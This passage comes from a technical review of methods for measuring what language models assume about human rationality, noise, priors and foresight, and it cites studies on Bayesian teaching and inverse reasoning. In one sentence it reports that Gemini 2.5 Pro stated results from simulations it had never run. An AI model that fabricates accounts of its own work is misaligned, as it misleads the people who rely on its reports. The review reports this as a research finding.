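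Telling GPT-4o to go through all the steps in a single prompt raised the figure only to 11.9%. ReAct and Reflexion, two general methods for making a model reason in rounds, reached 3.7% and 0.3%. Their answers shifted towards a preference for Chinese food, which fits the walker's last action but not the detour. When the Japanese restaurant was open, asking the questions separately gave the same hypothesis only 0.3%, so the method's answers depended on what the walker had found out. But the first study had no reference observer, so it cannot show whether 48.4% was too low or too high.

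In the second study, Gelpí and colleagues compared seven language models with a reference observer. They tested each model five times on each of ten paths, which differed in where the walker went and which restaurants were open. The table gives the correlation between each model's probabilities and the reference observer's.

| Language model | Model gives likelihoods, program updates | Model gives likelihoods and updates | One-shot answer |
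|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .943 | .971 | .219 |
| GPT-4o mini | .960 | .923 | −.099 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | .742 | .521 | −.099 |
| Gemma 2 | .680 | −.056 | not tested |
| Mixtral | .639 | .242 | .056 |
| GPT-3.5 | .620 | −.019 | −.151 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | .546 | .299 | −.110 |

The rows for GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 show that these models failed at the arithmetic. Their likelihoods were good enough for a program to reach roughly sensible conclusions, but the correlation vanished when the models did the updating themselves. GPT-4o could both estimate the likelihoods and update on them, but its one-shot answers were still poor, probably because it worked through the steps only when the procedure made it. Its one-shot answers alone could not have shown what it assumes about people.

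The same method raised GPT-4's accuracy on the goal questions of the MMToM-QA benchmark from 34.0% to 67.5%. On questions where the person had just updated a belief, GPT-4 scored 2.7% alone and 80.4% with separate likelihood questions. Guessing between two options would have scored about 50%, so GPT-4 alone was consistently making the same mistake.

GPT-4o's correlation of .94 is weak evidence about how much noise it attributes to people. The reference observer assumes that the walker takes the shortest path to its favourite restaurant, apart from the 1% of random moves mentioned earlier. Suppose two goals require different moves, and an error means making the other goal's move. Starting from even odds, an observer who assumes 1% errors is 99% sure of the goal after one move, and one who assumes 10% errors is 90% sure. After a second move in the same direction, they are 99.99% and 98.8% sure.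 A language model's inferences could therefore correlate almost perfectly with the reference observer's even if the model assumed ten times too many errors.

The walker also had no biases and no limit on how far ahead it planned. Its only weakness was that it could expect a closed restaurant to be open. The study provides good evidence that a language model can supply usable likelihoods for a nearly perfect agent, but it did not include agents who choose badly.

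### Recommending flights to simulated users

The simulated users in the flight recommendation task make no errors. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) had language models act as booking assistants for these users. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. Each user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so a user with −1 on price strongly prefers cheap flights. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 users, one for every combination of weights except all zeros. A user multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and always picks the flight with the highest total.

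In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. After every round, the experimenters test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The reference observer, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it eliminates every user whose weights would have led to a different flight. It then averages the weights of the remaining users, which stay equally likely, and recommends the flight with the highest total under that average. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

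Most of the language models barely improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, was right 37% of the time after one round and after five. Extending the conversation to 30 rounds did not help. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45% after the first round to 58% after the last. Human volunteers who played the assistant for a sample of the users went from 39% to 47%.

Qiu and colleagues then trained the smaller models on example conversations. In oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted, even in the first round, when it could not have known which one that was. In Bayesian teaching, the examples contained the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses. After five rounds, Gemma was right 61% of the time with oracle teaching and 76% with Bayesian teaching. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

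Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses worked better than training on right answers, even though some of the guesses were wrong. Qiu and colleagues had expected this because the guesses show what an observer should conclude from the evidence so far. They also tested two less interesting explanations. One was that wrong answers of any kind help by preventing overfitting. In that case random errors should have worked too, but Gemma reached only 45% after training on true answers with 40% random errors mixed in.

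The other explanation was that the Bayesian Assistant passed on a correct prior, because both it and the test treated all users as equally likely. Qiu and colleagues tested this by changing the Assistant's prior. The student model reached 76% accuracy when the Assistant used the uniform prior, 71% when it started from Gemma's own expectations about users, and 66% when it started from the opposite expectations. A correct prior therefore helps, but it accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

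Bayesian teaching also improved Gemma's accuracy on other tasks without further training, from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products. This matters for audits because the assumptions a language model applies to people can come from a teacher in a quite different setting. The teacher here assumed that users never make mistakes, although Gemma coped better than its teacher with users who sometimes did.

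As with the two-option questions of MMToM-QA, accuracy on the flight task measures how often a language model reaches the right conclusion but not how sure it is. The flight results therefore don't include an estimate of the β that the model attributes to the user.

### Moving too little or too far

Language models can also misweigh evidence that doesn't involve anyone's rationality. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model a series of 100 coin flips and asked for the probability of heads as the flips accumulated. An exact observer who starts with no view about the coin gives heads a probability of (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins better but often gave probabilities near 0 or 1 for coins that landed heads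 25% or 75% of the time.

Language models may favour an answer because of its position in a list, so Samanta and colleagues asked each question twice, once with A for heads and once with B for heads, and averaged the probabilities. The smallest Qwen model was off by 26 percentage points on average when each message contained one flip, and by 15 when each contained ten.

In another task, a language model reads up to 50 film ratings by one user, estimates which of four types the user belongs to (the inverse question), and predicts the user's rating of a new film (the forward question). The table gives the total variation distance from the exact answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the smallest and largest models in each family.

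| Language model | Distance for user type | Distance for new rating |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| LLaMA 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at inferring the type but worse at predicting the rating. The prompt listed the average rating that each type gives to each film, but not how much individual ratings vary around that average, which the exact calculation also used. The language models therefore had to assume an amount of variation, much as they have to assume a noise level when they predict a person's choices. Larger models may have assumed too little variation, which could explain their worse predictions and would fit their overconfidence about coins, but Samanta and colleagues did not test this.

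Models showed a similar gap between inferring something about a person and using it in a medical task. The strongest models assigned about 80% probability to the right description of how a patient reports symptoms, such as exaggerating them or playing them down, but this did not reliably improve their judgements of how urgent the case was. For several models, those judgements improved when the prompt stated the inferred reporting style outright.

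A language model that gives the same answer as the reference observer may still respond differently to the next piece of evidence. Suppose one observer has seen one head in two tosses and another has seen 20 heads in 40. Both put the chance of heads at 50%, but after one more head the first moves to 60% and the second only to 51%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this difference to measure how much weight language models give to earlier evidence. They gave nine open models a record of earlier tosses, added 16 new ones and used the change in each model's answer to calculate how many new tosses would balance the old evidence.

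An exact observer gives a record of 64 tosses the same weight as 64 new tosses, whether the record lists every toss or only states the totals. The language models gave a full list the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses, and a statement of the totals the weight of 9 to 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they gave both kinds of record the weight of 58 to 67 new tosses.

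An experimenter can likewise describe a simulated agent with a log of every action or with a summary such as "took tea in 40 of 64 cases". If the language model answers differently for the two descriptions, the difference would reflect how it processes evidence, not what it assumes about tea-drinkers. Having the model tally the actions first should reduce the difference, and adding a few more actions would test whether its answers keep changing as they should.

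### Finding out which part went wrong

Overreacting to evidence and expecting people to be too rational can lead to exactly the same inverse answer. In the tea example, the log odds that the colleague prefers tea after one choice are

log odds = prior log odds + c·β·(utility gap)

where c is 1 for an exact observer and higher for one who overreacts. With a gap of 2 and even prior odds, an answer of 88% means that c·β is 1. The language model may be treating the colleague as having a β of 1 and updating correctly, or it may have the correct β of 0.25 and be giving the evidence four times its proper weight. No number of inverse questions about choices like this one can separate the two, because they reveal only the product. A lopsided prior can also produce the same 88%.

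The remedy is to obtain each term separately. The experimenter asks how likely the colleague is to prefer tea before any choice, and then how likely a tea-lover and a coffee-lover would each be to take tea. A program combines the answers by Bayes' rule, and the experimenter compares the result with both the reference observer's answer and the one the language model gives when asked directly. The invented figures below show the pattern that each kind of error would leave:

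| Source of the error | Prior for tea | Chance of taking tea (tea-lover, coffee-lover) | Combined by program | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 62%, 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Behaviour model | 50% | 88%, 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Prior | 82% | 62%, 38% | 88% | 88% |
| Updating | 50% | 62%, 38% | 62% | 88% |

Real errors will often combine these. When they do, the experimenter can replace one term at a time with its true value and measure how much the gap shrinks.

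Qiu and colleagues did something close to this with Gemma, whose recommendations were right 37% of the time. First, they asked Gemma to rate the user's preference for each feature on a scale from 1 to 5 and had a program choose the flight from those ratings. Accuracy rose to 48%, so Gemma's stated beliefs contained information that its recommendations did not use. Then they gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user's preferences, but its own recommendations were still right only 38% of the time. Gemma was failing at a forward task, working out which flight a known set of preferences favours, but someone who saw only the 37% might have blamed its inferences about the user. Qiu and colleagues allow that a better way of presenting the preferences might have helped.

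Gemma's accuracy also depended on its prior, meaning its assumptions about users before any conversation. It was less accurate for users whose preferences were further from that prior. When the simulated users had preferences that human volunteers had reported, Gemma was right about 60% of the time because its prior suited them. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary of the work, describes untrained models as falling back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That example fits the prior Gemini 1.5 Pro stated, which favoured cheap and short flights, but not Gemma's, which leaned towards fewer stops and mostly assumed no preference about price. Either Gemma used a different rule, or its recommendations weren't based on the prior it stated, a possibility that Qiu and colleagues also raise.

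A language model's recommendations can become much more accurate while its stated beliefs do not. Bayesian teaching raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B's recommendations from 37% to 68%, but recommendations computed from its stated beliefs stayed at about 35%, so testing only those beliefs would have missed almost all of the improvement.

Asking for each probability in a separate conversation can produce contradictory answers. Filbry and colleagues asked language models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above various thresholds, and checked whether a single probability distribution could produce all the answers. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule of probability they tested. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, contradictions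 fell to 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An experimenter who collects the prior and the likelihoods in separate conversations may mistake this inconsistency for a failure to update. Asking for the probabilities of all possible actions together, and repeating the questions, should reduce the problem.

Asking everything in one conversation carries the opposite risk, that the model's current conclusion will influence the likelihoods it gives. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) guards against this by removing the current probability from the summary of evidence before asking a language model for a likelihood. The same precaution would suit an audit, since a model that has concluded that the colleague loves tea may overstate how often tea-lovers take it.

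Failed arithmetic is now a less likely explanation for current models' errors. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave language models the prior and every probability needed to identify a protein from the results. Without written reasoning, the models often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the exact calculation did. In a harder version with no closed-form solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and its errors nearly disappeared.

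In these protein worlds, the prompt includes all the likelihoods. Prompts about people usually don't, so a language model with perfect arithmetic can still reach a wrong conclusion if its model of human behaviour is wrong. Filbry and colleagues also tested language models with a game of twenty questions about animals. No outside source could supply a probability for every possible question and animal, so they computed the exact answer from the language model's own likelihoods. A language model therefore passes this test if it updates consistently, even if its likelihoods are wrong.

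## Recovering the noise level a language model attributes to people

A value of β can express how precisely a language model expects people to choose. An experimenter can estimate this value from either the model's forward answers or its inverse answers.

### Two estimates of β

Suppose a person chooses between two options, and the better one is worth Δ more to them. Under the softmax rule, the probability p that they take the better option satisfies

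log(p/(1 − p)) = β·Δ

The forward estimate of β is therefore the log odds of the predicted choice divided by Δ. For example, a prompt states how many points each drink is worth to a colleague. The language model gives the colleague a 62% chance of taking the better drink when the gap Δ is 1 point, 73% when it is 2 and 88% when it is 4. The log odds are 0.49, 0.99 and 1.99, so the estimate of β is about 0.5 in all three cases.

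The agreement between the three estimates is evidence that the softmax rule describes the model's answers. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) applies this rule to language models' own decisions. It uses softmax rather than a rule with normally distributed errors because softmax makes the log odds a straight line in the value gap. Under other assumptions about people, the estimates would differ. If the model assumed that people choose the worse option 10% of the time whatever the stakes, it would answer 90% at every gap, and the estimates would fall from 2.2 to 1.1 to 0.55. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a mixture of the two, in which a person follows the softmax rule 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. With two options, the probability of choosing the better one then never exceeds 95%. An experimenter who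 used only one gap could not tell these assumptions apart.

For the inverse estimate, the experimenter leaves open which drink the colleague prefers. Under one hypothesis, tea is worth Δ more than coffee, and under the other, coffee is worth Δ more than tea. The colleague then takes tea. The softmax rule makes this exp(β·Δ) times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so by Bayes' rule

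log odds after the choice − log odds before it = β·Δ

The experimenter asks the model for the probability of each hypothesis before and after the choice, repeats this for several values of Δ, and fits a line to the shifts. The slope of the line is the inverse estimate. A lopsided prior does not affect the slope because it cancels in the subtraction used to calculate each shift.

This formula holds only if the two gaps are equal and opposite. If the second hypothesis were that the colleague is indifferent, seeing them choose tea could at most double the odds, since an indifferent person takes tea half the time. Observers with high but quite different values of β would then give almost the same answer.

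### When the estimates disagree

With mirrored gaps and even prior odds, a consistent observer gives the same percentages when predicting choices from preferences as when inferring preferences from choices. The language model in the example should therefore assign probabilities of 62%, 73% and 88% to the colleague preferring tea after seeing one choice at gaps of 1, 2 and 4. If it assigns 73%, 88% and 98% instead, the inverse estimate is 1, twice the forward one. Either the model gives the evidence twice its proper weight, or it assumes people are more precise when it infers a preference from a choice than when it predicts a choice.

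The experimenter can tell these explanations apart by putting the likelihoods in the prompt. If the prompt says that tea-lovers take tea 62% of the time and coffee-lovers 38%, the right answer after one choice is 62%. If the model still answers 73%, it is overreacting to the evidence. If it answers 62%, the discrepancy came from its assumptions about people.

Underreaction to evidence would lower the inverse estimate of β. Imran and colleagues compared models' actual updates with the correct ones and found slopes of 0.30 to 0.48 across ten models from five families. A model with a forward β of 0.5 and a slope of 0.46 would have an inverse β of 0.23, which would make people seem about twice as noisy as the forward β implies. The slopes were also lower for evidence to which the model assigned a lower probability as text, so an unusual description of a choice might lower the estimate further.

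The length of the history can also affect the estimate of β. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play a repeated game against an opponent of one of two types, which differed in how often they took each action. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from a model's internal activations, to track what Llama 3.1 70B had inferred about the opponent's type. The model's updates were about the right size in early rounds but too small in later ones. If a model's stated answers followed the same pattern, an experimenter would get a lower β from the end of a long history than from the beginning, even though the person had not changed. The experimenter could check for this by comparing the two estimates.

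The model may also assign different utilities when the question changes form. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that the values models attach to things vary greatly with how a question is asked. Both estimates of β depend on those values.

### Rewards on an unknown scale

Both estimators use the gap stated in the prompt, but the language model may convert points to utility on a different scale. Forward answers of 62%, 73% and 88% imply a β of 0.5 if the model treats each point as one unit of utility, and a β of 1 if it treats each point as half a unit, because choices depend only on the product of β and utility. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves this for experts of differing reliability who compare pairs of options. The 2023 survey notes that researchers cannot identify β without a set of known rewards to calibrate it, and that the usual model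 of human feedback sets it to 1.

Fixing the scale in advance solves the problem mathematically. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) recovers players' rewards and noise in competitive games by assuming that the overall size of the rewards is known. If the assumed size is wrong, the method still recovers the relative importance of different rewards. In an audit, the same mistake would preserve the order of the drinks but make every estimate of β wrong by the same factor.

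Comparisons of β between people are safer because the utility scale cancels, as long as the language model gives both people the same utilities. For example, if the model predicts that a careful colleague will take the better drink 73% of the time and a hurried colleague 62% of the time, it attributes about twice as high a β to the careful one.

Payments offer another way to fix the scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates people's β by paying them different amounts for different outcomes and observing which they prefer. An experimenter could describe similar payments in a prompt. Suppose a model gives a colleague a 38% chance of choosing coffee over tea, and a 50% chance if the coffee comes with a dollar. The dollar raises the log odds by 0.49, so the implied β is about 0.5 per dollar. The experimenter doesn't need to know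 how much the colleague likes tea. This method assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the person. Given the inconsistencies described above, models' judgements may not fit any single dollar scale, so the experimenter should try several amounts.

A simple check is to double every number in the prompt. If the predicted log odds double, the model is treating the points as fixed units. If the predicted percentages stay the same, the model is probably scaling each gap relative to the other numbers in the prompt, and no single β per point describes its answers.

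### Sharp answers and precise people

A language model's answers can be more uniform than the behaviour it expects. Suppose a model estimates that a colleague takes tea 62% of the time. If an experimenter asks it 20 times which drink the colleague will take, it should answer "tea" every time, because tea is the best guess. Counting the answers would then give 100% for tea and an infinite β. Using the probability that the model assigns to the word "tea" has the same flaw, because it measures how likely the model is to give that answer, not how often it expects the colleague to take tea.

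The experimenter's settings can add to the effect. Language models choose each word by applying a softmax rule to internal scores, and a temperature setting controls how random the choice is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats those scores as utilities and the temperature as the amount of noise in the model's own decisions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 multiplies the log odds between any two answers by five. For the same colleague, a probability of 62% then becomes 92%, and the estimated β at a gap of 1 rises from 0.5 to 2.4.

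Asking the model for a percentage avoids most of this. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites earlier findings that word probabilities are usually much more concentrated than real human opinion, and that models do better when they state the distribution. Qiu and colleagues found the reverse on the flight task, where choosing flights using Gemma's word probabilities for ratings of the user's preferences was right 48% of the time, compared with 41% using the probabilities Gemma stated. However, that result measures how well Gemma identified the user's tastes, not whether its probabilities had the right spread, so stated percentages still seem the better starting point for estimating β.

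Stated percentages differ a lot between models. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models to distribute probability over 300 airports that a traveller might fly to. Answers varied more between Llama models of different sizes than between prompts given to any one model. An estimate of β for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same family.

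Instructions in the prompt can also set the noise level. When *AutoToM* asks a language model about an action, its prompt states that actions that don't fit the person's belief are very unlikely, unless the person is trying to hinder others. The prompt also includes an instruction to call an action likely if it is merely possible. An experimenter who estimated β from the answers would partly be measuring the effect of these instructions.

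A language model's own decisiveness, even when it plays a person, is separate from the noise it attributes to people. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) reports that language models standing in for human subjects drift towards profit-maximising choices and vary less than people do. An experimenter can measure the attributed noise by asking the model, "In 100 choices like this one, how many times would this colleague take tea?"

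### Whether the attributed noise follows the person

A single value of β does not show whether a language model has a fixed view of people or adjusts to each person. An experimenter can test this by simulating agents with different true values of β, showing the model each agent's past choices, estimating the β it attributes to each agent, and regressing the attributed values on the true ones. A flat line means the model makes the same assumption about everyone, while a line through the origin with a slope of 1 means it adapts fully. As of December 2026, no known study has run this regression.

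The past choices and the new question should involve different gaps. Otherwise a model could succeed by repeating the rate at which the agent took the better drink, without accounting for how precision relates to stakes. In the table, whose figures are calculated rather than observed, the past choices have a gap of 2 points and the new question has a gap of 4.

| True β | Rate in the history | Prediction with full adaptation | Prediction with β fixed at 0.5 | Prediction that repeats the rate |
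|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 73% | 88% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| Slope of attributed β on true β | | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The slope for the model in the last column is only the ratio of the two gaps, which makes the model seem to adapt halfway. If the question were about a gap of 2, the model would appear to adapt perfectly. Varying the gap in the question would reveal this dependence.

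A slope below 1 can also be reasonable. After 40 choices at a gap of 2 by an agent with a β of 0.25, the best estimate of β has a standard error of about 0.16. A sensible observer would combine this uncertain evidence with what it already expects of people, which pulls every estimate towards the middle and lowers the slope. The experimenter should therefore give the same histories to a reference observer that starts with a stated range of plausible values for β, and compare the two slopes. Both should approach 1 as the histories get longer. The scale a model uses for rewards does not affect this test as long as it is the same in the history and in the question. A model that treats each point as two units infers half the β per unit from the history, and the two errors cancel when it predicts the next choice.

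A less demanding test looks only at the direction of change. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had nine language models estimate lengths, positions and distances from images, then blurred the images. A good observer should rely less on a blurred image and more on what it expects from earlier trials. They scored whether each model's reliance on its expectations rose or fell, and ignored the size of the change because it depends on how well the model sees. Capable models often changed in the right direction, but high accuracy did not guarantee it. A corresponding test of what models assume about people would check whether a model draws weaker conclusions from an erratic person's choices than from a careful person's. Ma and colleagues studied perception, so their results do not predict how models would do on that test.

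### Studies of inconsistent users

Recent studies have tested language models with users who make mistakes, but have not estimated the β that the models attribute to those users. Qiu and colleagues made the simulated user in the flight task sometimes pick a flight other than the best one. Every assistant became less accurate as these errors became more common. However, at error rates between 10% and 60%, the version of Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant.

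The Bayesian Assistant does badly here because it assumes an infinite β, so a single mistaken choice makes it permanently rule out the user's true preferences. Gemma's imitation seems less absolute, which helps when users err, but this does not mean that Gemma had estimated how often they err. The right standard would be a reference observer given the error rate, but Qiu and colleagues did not include one.

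Qiu and colleagues also tested the assistants on 500 people, who rated how much they cared about each feature of a flight and then made five choices. All the assistants were less accurate than with simulated users because people's choices often didn't match their ratings. The researchers mention inattention and other biases as possible reasons. Some of the mismatch may also come from the ratings, since a few numbers can't capture everything a person wants from a flight. An experimenter therefore can't tell how much of real people's inconsistency is noise.

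*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tested personal assistants on simulated users who spread their choices over several options in known proportions. Counting past choices ranked the options fairly well but gave very inaccurate probabilities. Assistants that relied on a language model with a memory of past choices gave even less accurate probabilities. An assistant that recognises a user's favourite but not how often the user picks something else could easily attribute too high a β to that user. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models often cannot tell when a user's stated preferences don't determine the right action. A confident prediction in such a case would look like a high β even if it reflected no particular assumption about how precise the user is.

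In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) returned to the trained versions of Gemma and made either one or three of the user's five choices random. With one random choice, the models agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations about as often as before. With three, they agreed significantly less often. But three random choices left little to learn from, and even the Bayesian Assistant identified the user's preferred flight only 42% of the time, compared with 81% without random choices and 33% for guessing. Agreement also doesn't show whether a model noticed that the user was erratic, because the model could become less confident and still recommend the same flight.

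The same study also reports a β of 4, which controls how the Bayesian Assistant converts its estimates of each flight's value into probabilities and is not a noise level attributed to people. With a β of 1, the Assistant gives its top flight a probability of only 46%, while the two trained models gave their chosen flight an average of 74% and 72%. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried whole-number values of β from 0 to 10, and 4 brought the Assistant's probabilities closest to the models'.

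This β describes how strongly the recommender favours the flight it considers best for the user. The users chose without error, apart from the random choices in the two noisy test sets, so their true β was infinite. Training probably contributes to how strongly the models favour one flight, because it taught them to name a single flight. Their remaining uncertainty may come from not knowing the user's preferences. A recommender could be certain that the user never makes mistakes and still give two flights 50% each, because it doesn't know whether the user cares more about price or speed. To measure the β that these models attribute to users, an experimenter would have to state the user's preferences in full and ask how often that user would pick each flight.

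## Recovering the planning horizon and depth of reasoning a language model attributes to people

Someone who passes up a large reward for a small one may have made an error, which a low β would capture. Or they may care little about rewards that come late, or may not have thought far enough ahead to notice the large one. A language model's assumptions about foresight therefore need to be estimated separately from β.

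### Short horizons and discounting

A short planning horizon and a low discount factor γ can lead to the same choice. Suppose a person stands at a fork and can't turn back. One path gives a reward of 1 after one step, and the other gives a reward of 5 after four steps. A person who looks only three steps ahead takes the near reward. So does a person who looks further ahead but has a γ below about 0.585, because the far reward comes three steps later and 5γ³ is then less than 1.

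Suppose an observer sees the person take the near reward but doesn't know how much the person values either one. An observer who assumes long foresight and no discounting concludes that the person prefers the near reward, which is wrong in both cases above. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 concludes only that the far reward is worth less than eight times the near one. An observer who assumes a horizon of 3 learns nothing about the far reward.

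As in the corridor, a much larger far reward distinguishes the two kinds of short-sightedness. When the far reward is worth 50, the discounter with γ = 0.5 switches to the far path, but the three-step planner does not. The table shows what observers with different assumptions would answer if they also expected softmax noise with β = 1. In the forward question, the near reward is worth 1 and the far reward is worth more. In the inverse question, the person has taken the near reward, and the observer initially considers either reward equally likely to be the larger one for that person.

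| Assumption about the person | Forward: takes far path (larger reward 5) | Forward: takes far path (larger reward 50) | Inverse: prefers near reward (larger reward 5) | Inverse: prefers near reward (larger reward 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long foresight, no discounting | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| γ = 0.5 | 41% | 99% | 63% | 99% |
| Horizon of 3 steps | 27% | 27% | 58% | 58% |

The inverse answers for the two short-sighted assumptions are 41 points apart when the larger reward is 50, but only 5 points apart when it is 5. A change of wording could easily hide the 5-point difference.

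### Varying distance and reward

An experimenter could turn this example into a test by varying the size and distance of the far reward. At each distance, the experimenter looks for the switching point, the far reward at which the language model gives the two paths equal odds. If the near reward is 1 and the model assumes γ = 0.5, the switching point is 2 at two steps, 4 at three, 8 at four and 16 at five. If it assumes a horizon of 3, the switching point is 1 at two or three steps, and at four steps no reward is large enough. If it assumes hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the switching point rises linearly with distance, from 1.5 at two steps to 2 at three, 2.5 at four and 3 at five.

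*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses switching points in a similar way to infer how a person discounts future rewards. It assumes that the rewards are known and that two actions are equally valuable when the person switches between them. The prompt should therefore state the rewards. As Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, more reward functions fit the same behaviour when discount factors are unknown.

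The experimenter would ask the language model forward questions about people in general and about particular simulated agents, then show it the agents' choices and ask inverse questions. The experimenter would then fit two behaviour models to the answers, one with a horizon and a β and the other with a discount factor and a β, and check which better predicts answers left out of the fit. Both include β because noise also makes people miss the far reward, although it pulls predictions towards 50% rather than towards the near path.

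If a prompt tells the person that the right-hand path ends in a reward of 50, the person can choose that path without planning. Testing the planning horizon a model attributes to people therefore requires a task, such as a maze or a board game, in which the person has to work out a sequence of decisions. A test of discounting instead needs a single decision followed by a wait. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses choices between two delayed rewards to measure a model's own patience, partly because such choices separate patience from planning.

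The language model may also fail to find the far reward itself. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that language models write out what looks like a deep search, but short-sighted calculations drive their decisions. Such a model might predict that a person will take the near reward because the model itself overlooked the better path. The experimenter can check by asking the model for the best path, and exclude any puzzle it can't solve.

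### Weaker chess players and impatient choosers

As of December 2026, no known study has recovered a planning horizon or a discount factor that a language model attributes to people. The closest work concerns chess and delayed payments.

Predicting a weak chess player's move is a forward question, because the player's goal (winning) and rating are both known. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a neural network that predicts human moves for 11 rating bands and is a specialised chess program rather than a language model. They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake for the weakest players and the best move for the strongest. Probes recovered 172 features of the position, such as threats to particular pieces, from Maia-2's internal activations with about 96% accuracy, whatever the player's rating. Retraining only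 the final layer raised the share of best moves it predicted for players rated below 1200 from 14% to 83%.

Maia-2 therefore still represents what is on the board when it predicts weak play. But the features describe the position, not how far ahead a player looks, so Maia-2 may treat weak players as short-sighted, careless or both. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) leaves a similar question open for a language model connected to a chess network. In one position with a checkmate available, the model's attention concentrated on the mating pattern when the prompt gave a rating of 2000, and spread out towards the pieces' material value when it gave 1100. This difference is consistent with the model attributing either a shorter planning horizon or different priorities to the weaker player.

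An experimenter could distinguish short planning from noisy choice by comparing a model's predictions with simulated players that search only a few moves ahead and with others that search deeply but choose noisily. Lowering the skill level of the chess engine Stockfish produces only the noisy kind. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) explains that a lower level makes Stockfish choose inferior moves more often without reducing how deeply it searches. A language model would therefore be wrong to attribute a weakened Stockfish's mistakes to a short planning horizon.

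Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, inferred people's goals together with a budget that controls how long a planning algorithm runs. In three tasks, including predicting chess moves, this approach did as well as or better than models that add softmax noise to good decisions, and the inferred budgets correlated with players' skill. Applying the same method to a language model's predictions would estimate the budget the model attributes to each player.

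Research on delayed payments mostly measures models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, had models choose between a smaller sum today and $25, $55 or $85 after various delays. An experimenter could reuse this design but ask the model what a described person would choose.

A model can also rely on its assumptions about people when asked about its own patience. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a model's explanation that it answered one question by estimating a typical human response with hyperbolic discounting. According to the explanation, people start to switch when the choice is between 14 cents now and 20 cents in three weeks. If this account were accurate, the question would have measured the patience the model attributes to people. But the explanation also gives the increase from 14 to 20 cents as about 30%, when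 it is 43%, and a model's account of its reasoning may not describe how it reached the answer.

Coletta and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play other people: a person choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later, and a student deciding which day to miss a good film to write a report. They used the answers to train other agents to behave the same way, not to estimate a discount factor.

### What a guess reveals about other people's depth

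The closest evidence comes from games in which players reason about each other's reasoning. A player's move in these games contains information about how deeply the player expects the others to think. This depth is different from a planning horizon, because a player can reason deeply about a game that lasts one move.

In the best-known example, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A level-0 player ignores the others and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses 33, a level-2 player expects level 1 and guesses 22, and in general

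guess at level k = 50·(2/3)^k

Unlimited reasoning leads to 0. In this level-k model, a player always attributes exactly one level less than their own to everyone else.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. A level-k player expects level j, for each j below k, with probability

P(j) ∝ τ^j / j!

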